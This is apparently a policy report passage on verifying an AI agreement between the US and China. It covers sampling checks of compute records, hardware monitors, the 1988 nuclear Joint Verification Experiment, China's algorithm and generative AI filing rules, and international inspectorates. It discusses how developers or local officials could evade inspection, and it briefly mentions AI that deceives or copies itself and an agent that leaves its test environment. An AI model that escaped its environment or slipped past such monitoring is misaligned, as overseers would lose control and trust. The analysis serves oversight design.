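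The inspecting government needs only a small sample. If 2 percent of the records are false, each random check has a 98 percent chance of landing on a true one. The chance that 150 checks all land on true records is 0.98 to the 150th power, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors would find at least one false record about 95 percent of the time. The total number of records hardly matters, and 150 checks work about as well on 10 million records as on 10,000.

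| Share of records that are false | Chance that 150 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 53% | About 600 |
| 0.1% | 14% | About 3,000 |

A large violation is hard to hide in the records of all but the largest fleets. If a company with 1.65 million H100s secretly used 33,000 of them for a forbidden 100-day run, it would have to falsify 2 percent of its records for that period, if each record covered the same amount of chip time. A company with 330,000 chips would have to falsify 10 percent, and 29 checks would probably expose it.

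The figures assume that a check always recognizes a false record. If a check catches only half of false records, 150 checks have about a 78 percent chance of finding a 2 percent violation. Honest operators can also fail checks, because the same job can give slightly different results on different chips. If 1 percent of true records failed to match, 150 checks would produce one or two false alarms on average, and the governments would need to agree beforehand on how many mismatches counted as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that with methods based on sampling, it may be hard to tell small violations from statistical noise.

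Checking a sample of the records would expose far less than reading them all. But the trusted machine would need the model's weights to rerun the sampled jobs, so the weights would have to stay inside a secure room that neither side could enter alone. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would show mathematically that a computation was done correctly without anyone handing over the weights. Producing such a proof for a large model still takes far more computing than the work it confirms.

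### Infrastructure-based checks

The third approach collects evidence from the computing equipment. Some chips support confidential computing, in which the chip encrypts the data it is working on and signs a statement about the software it is running, so an outsider can check the statement without seeing the data. Outside the chips, network taps record the data that chips send each other, and power sensors measure how heavily the chips are being used.

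Network taps suit the claim about hall B because training a model needs far more traffic between groups of chips than running one does. A tap on the cables between groups could detect heavy traffic inconsistent with the claim. Power sensors would show whether the declared jobs accounted for all the chips' work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. That would remove one of the hardest requirements of an agreement, but testing models for safety and finding hidden sites would still require other tools.

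Washington already has its own reason to develop such equipment, namely enforcing its export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines enforcement methods that could be ready in about a year and would check where chips are, who uses them and whether the use is forbidden. It adds that these methods could help monitor future international agreements. Chinese officials would notice this overlap too, since such a device could expose smuggled chips just as a declaration could.

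### How ready the tools are

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. One possible scheme would put simple verification devices in data centers and build a separate data center, checked by both sides, where sampled jobs could run confidentially. Harack and colleagues were less sure about detecting and responding to emergencies in AI systems, which they rated unverifiable in 2025 and perhaps verifiable after five years.

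| Tool | What it could confirm | State of development | Need to enter the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Usable now, reliability unclear | No, but officials need to reach staff |
| Chip count | The most computing a site could do | Usable now | Yes, repeatedly |
| Confidential computing | Which software a chip ran | In some recent Nvidia chips, at limited scale | Not for each check, if both sides trust the chip maker |
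| Re-running sampled jobs | Whether records are true | Pilot on one rack | Yes, to install recorders and guard the trusted machine |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the claim | Prototypes and research | Yes, to install and seal them |
| Power sensors | Whether declared jobs explain all the work | Research | Yes, to install and seal them |

The pilots are small, and each rack they use holds a tiny fraction of the chips in a frontier data center. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a system that combines network taps with re-running jobs on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's other projects include power analysis and ways of confirming that a chip's memory has been wiped. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded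 team tries to defeat the methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a better test than a demonstration by the maker, but both descriptions come from companies that want customers for the technology.

The British AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried out confidential computing for outside evaluations. A Lawfare article argued that their approach could already work at scale and that confidential computing was probably enough to get verification started. But the three organizations were cooperating, and it is much easier to verify claims by an American company that wants to help a British evaluator than claims by a Chinese company with reasons to mislead an American evaluator. The field is young but active. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to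 produce trustworthy evidence about AI development at a workshop in May.

Even a narrow scope would require letting foreigners into Chinese data centers. Someone has to install the taps and sensors, confirm that they are connected to the right cables and return to check the seals. A Chinese technician could do the work while foreigners watched, or both sides could train staff for a neutral agency, but photographs from the site would not convince Washington. Under the narrow scope, however, visitors would handle their own equipment and have no reason to open a company's files.

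David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said of China in September that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was largely right that compliance with detailed rules on training can't be verified today, but wrong if he meant that chip counts can't be. Harack and colleagues estimate that verifying the rest depends on whether governments fund the research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

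### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union once prepared for verification by testing the tools together. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it by the mid-1980s, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The Soviet government preferred to measure explosions from seismic waves recorded at a distance. The US government argued that this gave uncertain results because the strength of the signal also depends on the rock.

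The Americans favored measuring the explosion with a cable lowered into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers can calculate the size of the explosion from how quickly the cable shortens. Foreigners have to work at the test site to do this, but they don't have to see the bomb.

On 17 August 1988 the United States exploded a bomb in Nevada while Soviet scientists measured it. On 14 September the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, while American scientists did the same. The two sides could then compare results from both methods. In June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol with detailed measurement rules, and the treaty took effect that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

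Amodo cites the experiment as a model, and the parallel is useful. Each side wanted to know only the size of the explosion, and each country hosted the other. The experiment did not oblige either government to accept the method in a treaty, so both could first learn whether it worked. It also built on work by independent scientists. In 1986, American seismologists working with an environmental group set up instruments near Semipalatinsk under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

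An AI version could use a model whose weights are already public. Chinese and American engineers would bring their taps and sensors to a small data center in each country, or to a third country such as Singapore. The hosts would run the public model for a month and secretly start a training run on some days, and the visitors would try to identify those days. Neither side would reveal a frontier model, and both would learn how often the equipment missed a violation or raised a false alarm. Beijing could describe the exercise as scientific exchange, which Chinese officials already favor.

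The 1988 experiment is weaker evidence that Beijing would go further. Reagan and Gorbachev had already decided to improve relations, and each country knew how to build the weapons the other was testing. An explosion is a single event at an announced time, while a data center runs continuously. Although the measurement was narrow, foreign teams had to spend time at one of the most secret sites in each country.

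Beijing has been willing to work with American weapons laboratories on technical safeguards before. In July 1998, Chinese and American nuclear laboratories jointly demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The exchanges soon ended, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets.

### What one true claim leaves out

A developer that wanted to break an agreement would do so where inspection was weakest. Suppose sampling gives a 95 percent chance of catching false records in declared data centers, but outsiders have only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data center. The developer would build the hidden site, and its chance of being caught would be 20 percent. That is below the 30 percent at which cheating stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example of reciprocal visits, and better sampling at declared sites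 would not raise it.

A claim can also be true without serving its purpose. Hall B might run only a finished model for 100 days, as promised, but use it to write millions of worked solutions to programming problems. A hall elsewhere could then train a new model on them. Developers now use large amounts of computing to generate training material this way, which blurs the boundary between running a model and training one. Negotiators could require operators to say where the outputs went, but inspectors would then have to follow data between companies, which would reveal much more than inspecting one hall.

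Better algorithms also weaken a compute limit. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that they may quickly raise what developers can do with a given amount of computing. If developers needed half as much each year for the same result, a training run that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. A limit set in 2026 would then permit models that the two governments had meant to prevent. They could lower it to 1.25 × 10^25, but about 4,100 H100s could exceed that in 100 days, so inspectors would have to visit many smaller sites.

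Whole-lab inspection would close most of these gaps but expose nearly everything Cai wants to protect. Short of that, each additional claim checked makes the agreement harder to evade but gives Beijing more to lose. It would make sense to start with claims that are useful on their own, such as a chip count that clears smaller companies, and add others as the tools improve.

### Whose equipment to trust

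Chinese and American officials would not trust the same devices. In confidential computing, the chip maker's cryptographic key authenticates what the chip reports. An American inspector could probably rely on Nvidia's key in a Chinese data center, but would have much less reason to rely on Huawei's, since Beijing could order the company to sign a false statement. A Chinese inspector in Virginia would have the same doubt about Nvidia's key. Chinese data centers increasingly contain Huawei chips, so the method would cover less of China's computing over time.

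The Chinese government would be at least as suspicious of a monitoring device from an American supplier as it was of Nvidia's H20 chip. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing may also have had commercial motives, since it wants companies to buy Chinese chips.

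Separate devices are more promising because they can be simple, and both countries could design them together and publish the plans. Under the 1990 nuclear testing protocol, the visiting team brought two identical sets of measuring equipment, and the host could pick one for use and keep the other to examine. AI inspectors could do something similar with network taps. If a supplier had secretly altered one device in ten, taking apart 29 chosen at random would probably expose it, provided the examiners could recognize the alteration. Baker and colleagues list that last step, comparing a finished chip with its published design, as an unsolved problem.

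Officials in Beijing would also want to know whether a device could do more than record. Some proposed mechanisms would disable chips if the owner broke the rules, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. That requirement might reassure a company, but it would be less likely to reassure a government that already suspects the United States of building hidden controls into its chips. A first agreement would therefore have a better chance if the equipment could only record.

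## China's algorithm registry and generative AI filing: a domestic basis for outside review

Chinese AI companies already report on their systems to an outside reviewer, their own government. They have had to file recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator, the CAC, since 2022, and generative AI services since 2023. These filings contain some of what a foreign inspector would want to know, and if they contained all of it, Beijing could produce declarations with little extra effort. But Chinese officials designed the system mainly to control what AI products tell the public.

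### The algorithm registry

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They cover software that generates content, personalizes feeds, ranks items, filters search results or makes scheduling decisions, such as which courier gets an order, according to the law firm Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI regulation, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). A company must file only if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability", which in practice means it could influence what many people think or help them organize, as most popular apps could. In January 2023, rules on synthetic text, voice and images extended the filing duty to companies that supply such technology to others.

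The company has ten working days after launch to submit its file. According to *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026), the file describes the algorithm's type, field of use, core logic and training data sources, and includes the company's own risk assessment. The CAC then has 30 working days to check the documents and issue a number, which the company must display. Officials can carry out their own assessment later, but they do not have to run the algorithm before registering it.

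The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found that anyone familiar with an app could almost have guessed its entry in the public registry, so a foreign government reading the registry learns roughly what the app's users already know. But the manual for companies filing algorithms showed that the CAC was collecting much more than it published.

The size and makeup of the registry are uncertain. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* counts more than 1,400 algorithms in January 2026, 12 percent of them generative AI. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares the Chinese and British registers, puts the generative share at nearly 88 percent by 2025. The two papers probably counted different lists.

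### How a generative AI service gets approved

The interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and added a more demanding procedure. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the result as "dual filing", because a chatbot needs both an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a generative AI filing that starts with the provincial one. The second filing works roughly as follows:

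1. The company tests its training data and its model against a published standard, or hires someone else to do it.
2. It sends the results to the provincial CAC, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labeling data.
3. Provincial officials review the file and put their own questions to the model. They can ask for changes.
4. The central CAC completes the filing and publishes the name of the model, the company, its province and a number.

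A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model can register it with the local CAC instead.

The review sometimes includes a visit. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had come to companies' offices to question their models, and that one developer failed at first and needed months to pass.

TC260, a technical committee on cybersecurity standards, published the test requirements in February 2024 as TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and kept the same basic approach. The table gives the minimum figures from TC260-003.

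| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
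| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

Developers must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. TC260-003 lists 31 risks to test for. The first group covers threats to "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or split the country, and others cover discrimination, business misconduct and violations of personal rights. Another test is meant to stop developers from passing by having their models refuse everything political. Some of its questions concern China's system of government and history, which a model must be able to discuss in an acceptable way.

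ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes a disagreement over whether filing amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who say that many companies now only have to register their security assessments locally. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment writes that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. The time filing takes supports Sheehan's view, since Beijing's city government presents an average of two months as an achievement, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Huawei also checks filings before it admits AI products to its app store, so an unfiled service can lose customers.

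The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had filed 64 generative AI services by December 2023 (Cui 2025). The number has since grown almost twentyfold, and the latest official count is in the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
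| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that the totals do not equal the number of models or companies. The totals also leave out most activity at the frontier. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* notes that the registry does not account for updates, so all the models that DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot released in 2025 appear as three entries, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. In September and October 2026 the CAC added 133 services and recorded a change to only one existing filing.

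American companies go through the same process when they want Chinese customers. In July 2026 the CAC listed Apple Intelligence among seven newly filed services that run on phones, according to Sina's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). A Chinese negotiator could cite this as proof that an American company can accept Chinese review. But Apple did so to sell a product in China, and the review gave Chinese officials no right to enter an American laboratory.

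### What a complete file would miss

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the ceiling in the earlier examples. Its engineers use the model for six months to write code and run experiments. The company then trains a smaller model on the larger one's outputs and releases it as a public chatbot.

If a company released a chatbot to the public but kept a larger model for internal use, only the chatbot would need a filing, because the 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The file would show that the chatbot refuses questions about overthrowing the state, and the entry on training data might indicate that a larger model existed. But the company would not have to file the larger model, report how much computing it used or test whether it could break into foreign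 networks. If training the larger model violated a compute ceiling, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could process the chatbot's file correctly without learning of the violation.

The pass marks would not suit tests for dangerous capabilities either. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable when the typical bad answer is insulting or politically awkward. If the questions were about making a pathogen more contagious, even one useful answer could be too many. Refusals also don't show what a model can do. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, so an evaluator would have to test its dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed.

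TC260-003 tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these, so a company could satisfy the clause without doing anything an inspector could check.

### Toward frontier risks

Chinese rules have come closer to addressing these dangers since 2025. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI that covers ethics and risk monitoring and assessment, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Draft rules on ethics reviews, issued that August, would require a further expert review for some research, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems. The draft rules could apply to a model before any public release, which the filing system can't do.

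Companies must now also report incidents. Under measures issued in September 2025, most network operators must tell the provincial CAC about a relatively serious cybersecurity incident within four hours. The same month, TC260 published an emergency guide for generative AI. It calls for an immediate report when, for example, a serious type of incident happens five times in 24 hours or affects more than 10,000 users. Its examples of serious incidents include grave violations of core socialist values and large data leaks. Beijing would therefore probably learn quickly of a chatbot that insulted the Party in front of a large audience. It is less clear whether the guide would cover an agent that quietly left its test environment, which is the kind of event the incident channel with Washington is supposed to handle.

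Much of the work in 2026 concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. In April the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, began testing agents' "skills", which are packaged modules that connect an agent to outside tools and data. The tests cover 15 indicators, including whether operators can control how an agent uses the modules, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry newsletter. *网信产业动态周报* also reported that in July the authorities published seven guidance standards for connecting agents, which include identity codes and rules on how agents describe their abilities and call tools. With a reliable identity code, investigators could trace an action back to a particular agent, but companies do not have to follow guidance standards.

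Lee and Hedlin write that the CAC has recently demanded controls on how AI systems behave, traceable models, safety tests, and protection against system vulnerabilities and loss of control. These subjects are much closer to what frontier verification would cover than those of its earlier requirements. For a foreign government, the important question is whether the CAC attaches tests and thresholds to the new requirements, as TC260 did for political content.

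Rules issued in April 2026 for chatbots that imitate people cover deployment, operation, upgrades and termination, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). If the CAC took the same approach with the most capable models, it would learn about updates that are not recorded in the current registry.

Training compute remains the largest gap. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reported in late 2025 that TC260 was planning guidelines on AI accelerator chips and on machines sold with a large model already installed. These guidelines concern the security of the equipment and would not reveal how many chips a company owns or what it has trained on them.

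### From filings to declarations

Beijing could plausibly build declarations on the filing system. Chinese developers have compliance staff who know how to document training data and test results for officials. The 2023 measures already require a company under inspection to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works, and to give officials technical help. For the largest developers, the CAC could add entries for the number of operations, data center and dates of each big training run, and for the results of tests for dangerous abilities. It would also have to drop the exemption for models that the public never uses.

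Such a declaration could be quite short. The state would already hold the supporting records, so a company would not have to prepare a separate set for foreigners. Companies in both countries often complain that new reporting duties are unworkable, but Chinese companies would find that hard to argue in this case.

But accepting review by one's own government shows nothing about willingness to accept review by foreigners. A developer answers the CAC's questions because the CAC can keep its products off the market, and it expects the answers to stay in China. The 2023 measures require officials who take part in reviews to protect state and commercial secrets. The CAC could not simply forward its files to Washington, and Chinese companies face penalties if they send the files abroad without permission.

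The auditors' case supports this objection. Years of inspections by China's own regulators apparently did nothing to open the accounting firms to American inspectors. Beijing let them in only under threat of delisting. Domestic oversight did help in practice, because the firms kept audit papers that foreign inspectors could use as soon as Beijing admitted them.

American officials would also have reason to doubt a declaration compiled by the CAC, because the agency belongs to a government that wants its developers to catch up with American ones. If a Chinese company had exceeded a ceiling, the CAC might be the first to know but be unwilling to disclose it. The filing system would make a declaration easier to prepare, but Washington would still need an independent check.

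### A safety institute that does not test models

An American team that wanted to agree on test methods with a Chinese counterpart would probably start with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its organizers launched it in February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit, and described it as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. Those institutes test models themselves, but CnAISDA mostly represents China abroad and advises the government, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on interviews and Chinese documents.

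CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. Its contact details are at Tsinghua. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that in October 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget and an ambiguous relationship with the government, although an official from the National Development and Reform Commission had publicly confirmed that the government backed it. The main problem is that CnAISDA cannot order a company to hand over a model. Its structure matters less, since Canada and France also built their institutes as networks.

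Two of its members would complicate cooperation with Washington, where some officials worry about military-civil fusion. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on an export blacklist in March 2025. An arm of another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, says it provides testing services for the military industry and turns civilian innovations into military products and military innovations into civilian ones.

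Some of the members do test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, published a framework for managing frontier risks and an analysis that applied it to Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues considered this work a significant step forward because earlier Chinese work had largely neglected strategic deception and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory used software from the British AI Security Institute, so foreign researchers could compare methods directly. But its researchers did this work voluntarily, and no rule requires developers to let them test a model before release.

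Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, similar to those that developers made at the Seoul AI summit. Elmgren and colleagues reported that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025. A reader replied that the second round was only a plan for future work, which companies had not been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had published accounts of how they had met the original commitments. As this dispute shows, outsiders can establish little from promises that no official body checks.

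Lee and Hedlin describe the same gap between authority and expertise that Asia Society found. Some agencies that oversee AI companies lack technical skill, while many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes that have no right to examine a company's best models or internal records. Lee and Hedlin suggest that the CAC set safety expectations and the form of reports, while technical bodies develop the tests. The commerce ministry would keep control of technology exports, so it could still block whatever the others agreed to share.

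According to Lee and Hedlin, officials from the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission have visited the laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin point to a framework from the developer Z.ai and Concordia AI as a possible template. It would allow full publication of models in a green zone, limit access to those in a yellow zone while researchers examine the weights, and hold back those in a red zone. China has not yet decided who would evaluate models to assign them to zones.

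Until it does, an agreement on testing would have a practical weakness that better political relations would not fix. Washington could ask for evidence that a Chinese model had passed an agreed test, and Beijing might have no agency able to give an authoritative answer. The number of Chinese developers adds to the difficulty. *China's AI Policies*, a working draft by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts 15 Chinese organizations that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with four American ones.

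### Cities that compete for AI companies

A treaty would bind the central government, but local officials would carry out much of it. Local governments in China adapt and carry out national rules instead of writing competing ones, as Jernite and colleagues explain. Beijing would therefore avoid the conflict between state and federal law that an American president would face. But the officials who check a company may also depend on it for growth, tax revenue and prestige, and local state-owned investors may hold shares in it.

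Beijing's municipal government already treats filings as an achievement. In January 2026 it announced in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) that the city had more than 200 filed models, about 30 percent of the national total. It also gives companies one-on-one guidance to speed up filing. This is sensible industrial policy and does not show that officials overlook violations, but an office that wants more approved models has a weak incentive to look for reasons to reject one.

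Local officials would be more tempted to protect companies under a treaty. If a developer that was a midsize city's best-known employer planned a training run above the agreed ceiling, officials there would know that by reporting it they could lose the company and perhaps their promotions. They could accept a declaration that splits the run into several smaller ones, or warn the company before inspectors arrive. The central government might then send Washington false figures even while keeping the agreement in good faith.

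Chinese local governments have falsified pollution data. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air monitors to lower the readings, and courts later jailed several people for it. Around the same time, the central government began sending inspection teams to the provinces, starting with Hebei. It also automated the monitors and took control of the data. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022) that reported levels of larger particles rose by about 35 percent after automation, which suggests that earlier figures had hidden a good deal of pollution.

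Beijing enforces its AI rules partly through central campaigns. In the first phase of one that began in April 2026, provincial CACs took action against more than 14,000 AI websites, apps and agents, according to etnet's *內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*. The campaign targeted missing filings, weak content filters and unlabeled AI content, among other violations. Beijing can evidently enforce its rules on a large scale when it decides to, but thousands of products had been breaking them before the campaign. Verification would need steadier attention, because a forbidden training run could start and finish between two campaigns.

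The pollution comparison probably overstates the risk at the leading laboratories. China has thousands of polluting factories but only a few companies that could train a frontier model, and central officials already visit those companies. Local evasion is more likely at companies that rent out computing power and at data centers in poorer provinces that are counting on such centers for growth, so inspectors would look for undeclared chips there.

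Local evasion also gives Beijing its own reason to want better monitoring. Like the automated air monitors, a sealed recorder that sent readings straight to the capital would keep city officials from altering them. Beijing could install such devices to control its own provinces before deciding whether to share any readings with another government.

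## United Nations auspices: whether an international body would be easier to accept

If Beijing ever decided to share readings from its data centers, it might rather send them to an international agency than to Washington. Chinese officials call for a leading UN role in most of their statements on AI governance, and inspectors from two international organizations already work in China. But Beijing seems to have admitted those inspectors mainly because of what they would check and what China gained, and much less because of who sent them. A UN inspectorate might therefore find it harder to get into Chinese laboratories than those statements suggest.

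### What Beijing wants from the United Nations

Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote, so China can win there with the support of developing countries, many of which also want easier access to AI. In 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-backed resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said in October that China then formed a group of friendly states to continue this work, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026).

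China could use its Security Council veto to block sanctions if inspectors found a violation. It could not use the veto to keep inspectors out of a data center, because the veto does not apply in the governing bodies of inspection agencies. The United States also has a veto, so neither country could expect the UN to punish the other.

Beijing is less supportive of equal voting when it loses. In 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks, with China in the minority. China's delegation to the OPCW (2019) then complained of an approach in which "only the number of votes counts" and asked members to return to consensus. The UN role Beijing wants is probably one in which a majority can't overrule it.

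Beijing's requests on AI fit that preference. In the arms control white paper that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in November 2025, the government called for the UN to have a "pivotal role" in rules for emerging technologies, with every country taking part. It added that rules written by blocs of countries could not replace universal ones. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the Chinese ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called the UN the main channel and asked for a focus on capacity building. He defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

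Beijing also uses forums outside the UN. It founded its own AI cooperation organization in Shanghai, and Yeni Şafak reported that Guo called the talks with Washington in September an "important pathway" while also asking for a central UN role.

Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, came closest to asking for checks in July 2023. He told the Security Council that countries should strengthen "the detection and evaluation of the entire life cycle of AI", so that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence, cited the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. That is a fair reading, but Zhang did not say who would do the evaluating. A body with no inspectors would satisfy nearly everything China has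 requested at the UN on AI if it trained officials, published standards and brought ministers together.

In other fields, the Chinese government has explicitly endorsed verification. The white paper supports an "internationally verifiable" ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, though it accepts negotiations only in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus and has not completed a treaty since the 1990s. But for its existing nuclear forces, the government holds that transparency should be voluntary and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most. Much would therefore depend on whether Beijing came to see frontier AI as an industry, like chemicals, or as part of its deterrent.

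### Chemical inspectors

The OPCW, which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, cooperates with the UN but is not a UN agency. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) has nonetheless called it an important part of "the international system with the United Nations at its core". Beijing would therefore probably accept a separate treaty organization for AI as consistent with its support for the UN.

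China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other country, and 508 of them were at civilian plants. The total reached 710 by March 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China also submits declarations of its chemical facilities. An office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology coordinates the work, with counterparts in the provinces and in some cities and counties.

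A copy of China's 2016 report on its compliance, available on QQ Books, gives a breakdown for that year's 39 inspections:

| What the inspectors visited | Inspections |
|---|---|
| Plants with Schedule 2 chemicals, which have limited civilian uses and could help make weapons | 8 |
| Plants with Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities | 7 |
| Other chemical plants | 13 |
| Chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned during the Second World War | 11 |

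In one of the visits to Schedule 2 plants, the inspectors took and analyzed samples. The convention also limits the burden on a host. A country can receive at most 20 inspections a year at plants in the second and third rows combined, which is the number China received. These visits normally last no more than 24 hours, and the host gets five days' notice. Negotiators on AI could copy these limits for counting chips, since a company would struggle to remove 20,000 chips from a data center in five days without anyone noticing. Five days' notice would be far too long for finding a suspicious training job, because the operator could stop it before the inspectors arrived.

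The managed-access rules were written for challenge inspections, in which one member accuses another of cheating. The host may cover equipment, remove papers and limit the analysis of samples to whether particular listed chemicals are present. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that no violation is hidden in the part it has closed. The accusing country's nationals cannot join the team. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so China's 710 inspections are good evidence of how it treats routine visits but provide almost no evidence of how it would respond to an accusation.

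Several factors made the Chemical Weapons Convention easier for China to accept. China declared former production facilities but no stockpile of its own, so it had little to give up. Countries that stayed outside the convention faced limits on trade in listed chemicals, which would have hurt China as a growing exporter. All members, including the United States, also had the same obligations.

Beijing also gains from some of the inspections. By the end of 2016, 107 of the 467 inspections in China had concerned the abandoned Japanese weapons. Japan is responsible for destroying them and has missed four deadlines, and the white paper calls for stronger OPCW verification of the work. These inspectors are mainly checking another government's conduct, not China's. An AI agreement would have to offer Beijing something comparable, most obviously information about American developers.

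OPCW inspections in China slowed during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022 the OPCW's director-general said that travel restrictions in China would prevent the organization from completing that year's industrial inspections. China's delegation to the OPCW (2022) rejected this claim, said that China was working to resume the visits, and asked the OPCW's staff to respect its COVID-19 policy. China received an average of about 29 inspections a year from 2017 through 2024, compared with 39 in 2016. The slowdown shows that a host can delay inspectors for months without formally refusing them, and such a delay could outlast a large training run, which may take only about 100 days. The pandemic disrupted inspections in many countries, so the slowdown is not evidence that China was hiding anything.

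### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an autonomous organization that reports to the UN. China joined in 1984 and surprised the agency's annual conference the following year by offering to open some civilian plants to inspection. It was the last of the five recognized nuclear powers to do so, and the Soviet Union had just received its first inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times. China was also trying to buy foreign reactors at the time, which gave it a commercial reason to look responsible.

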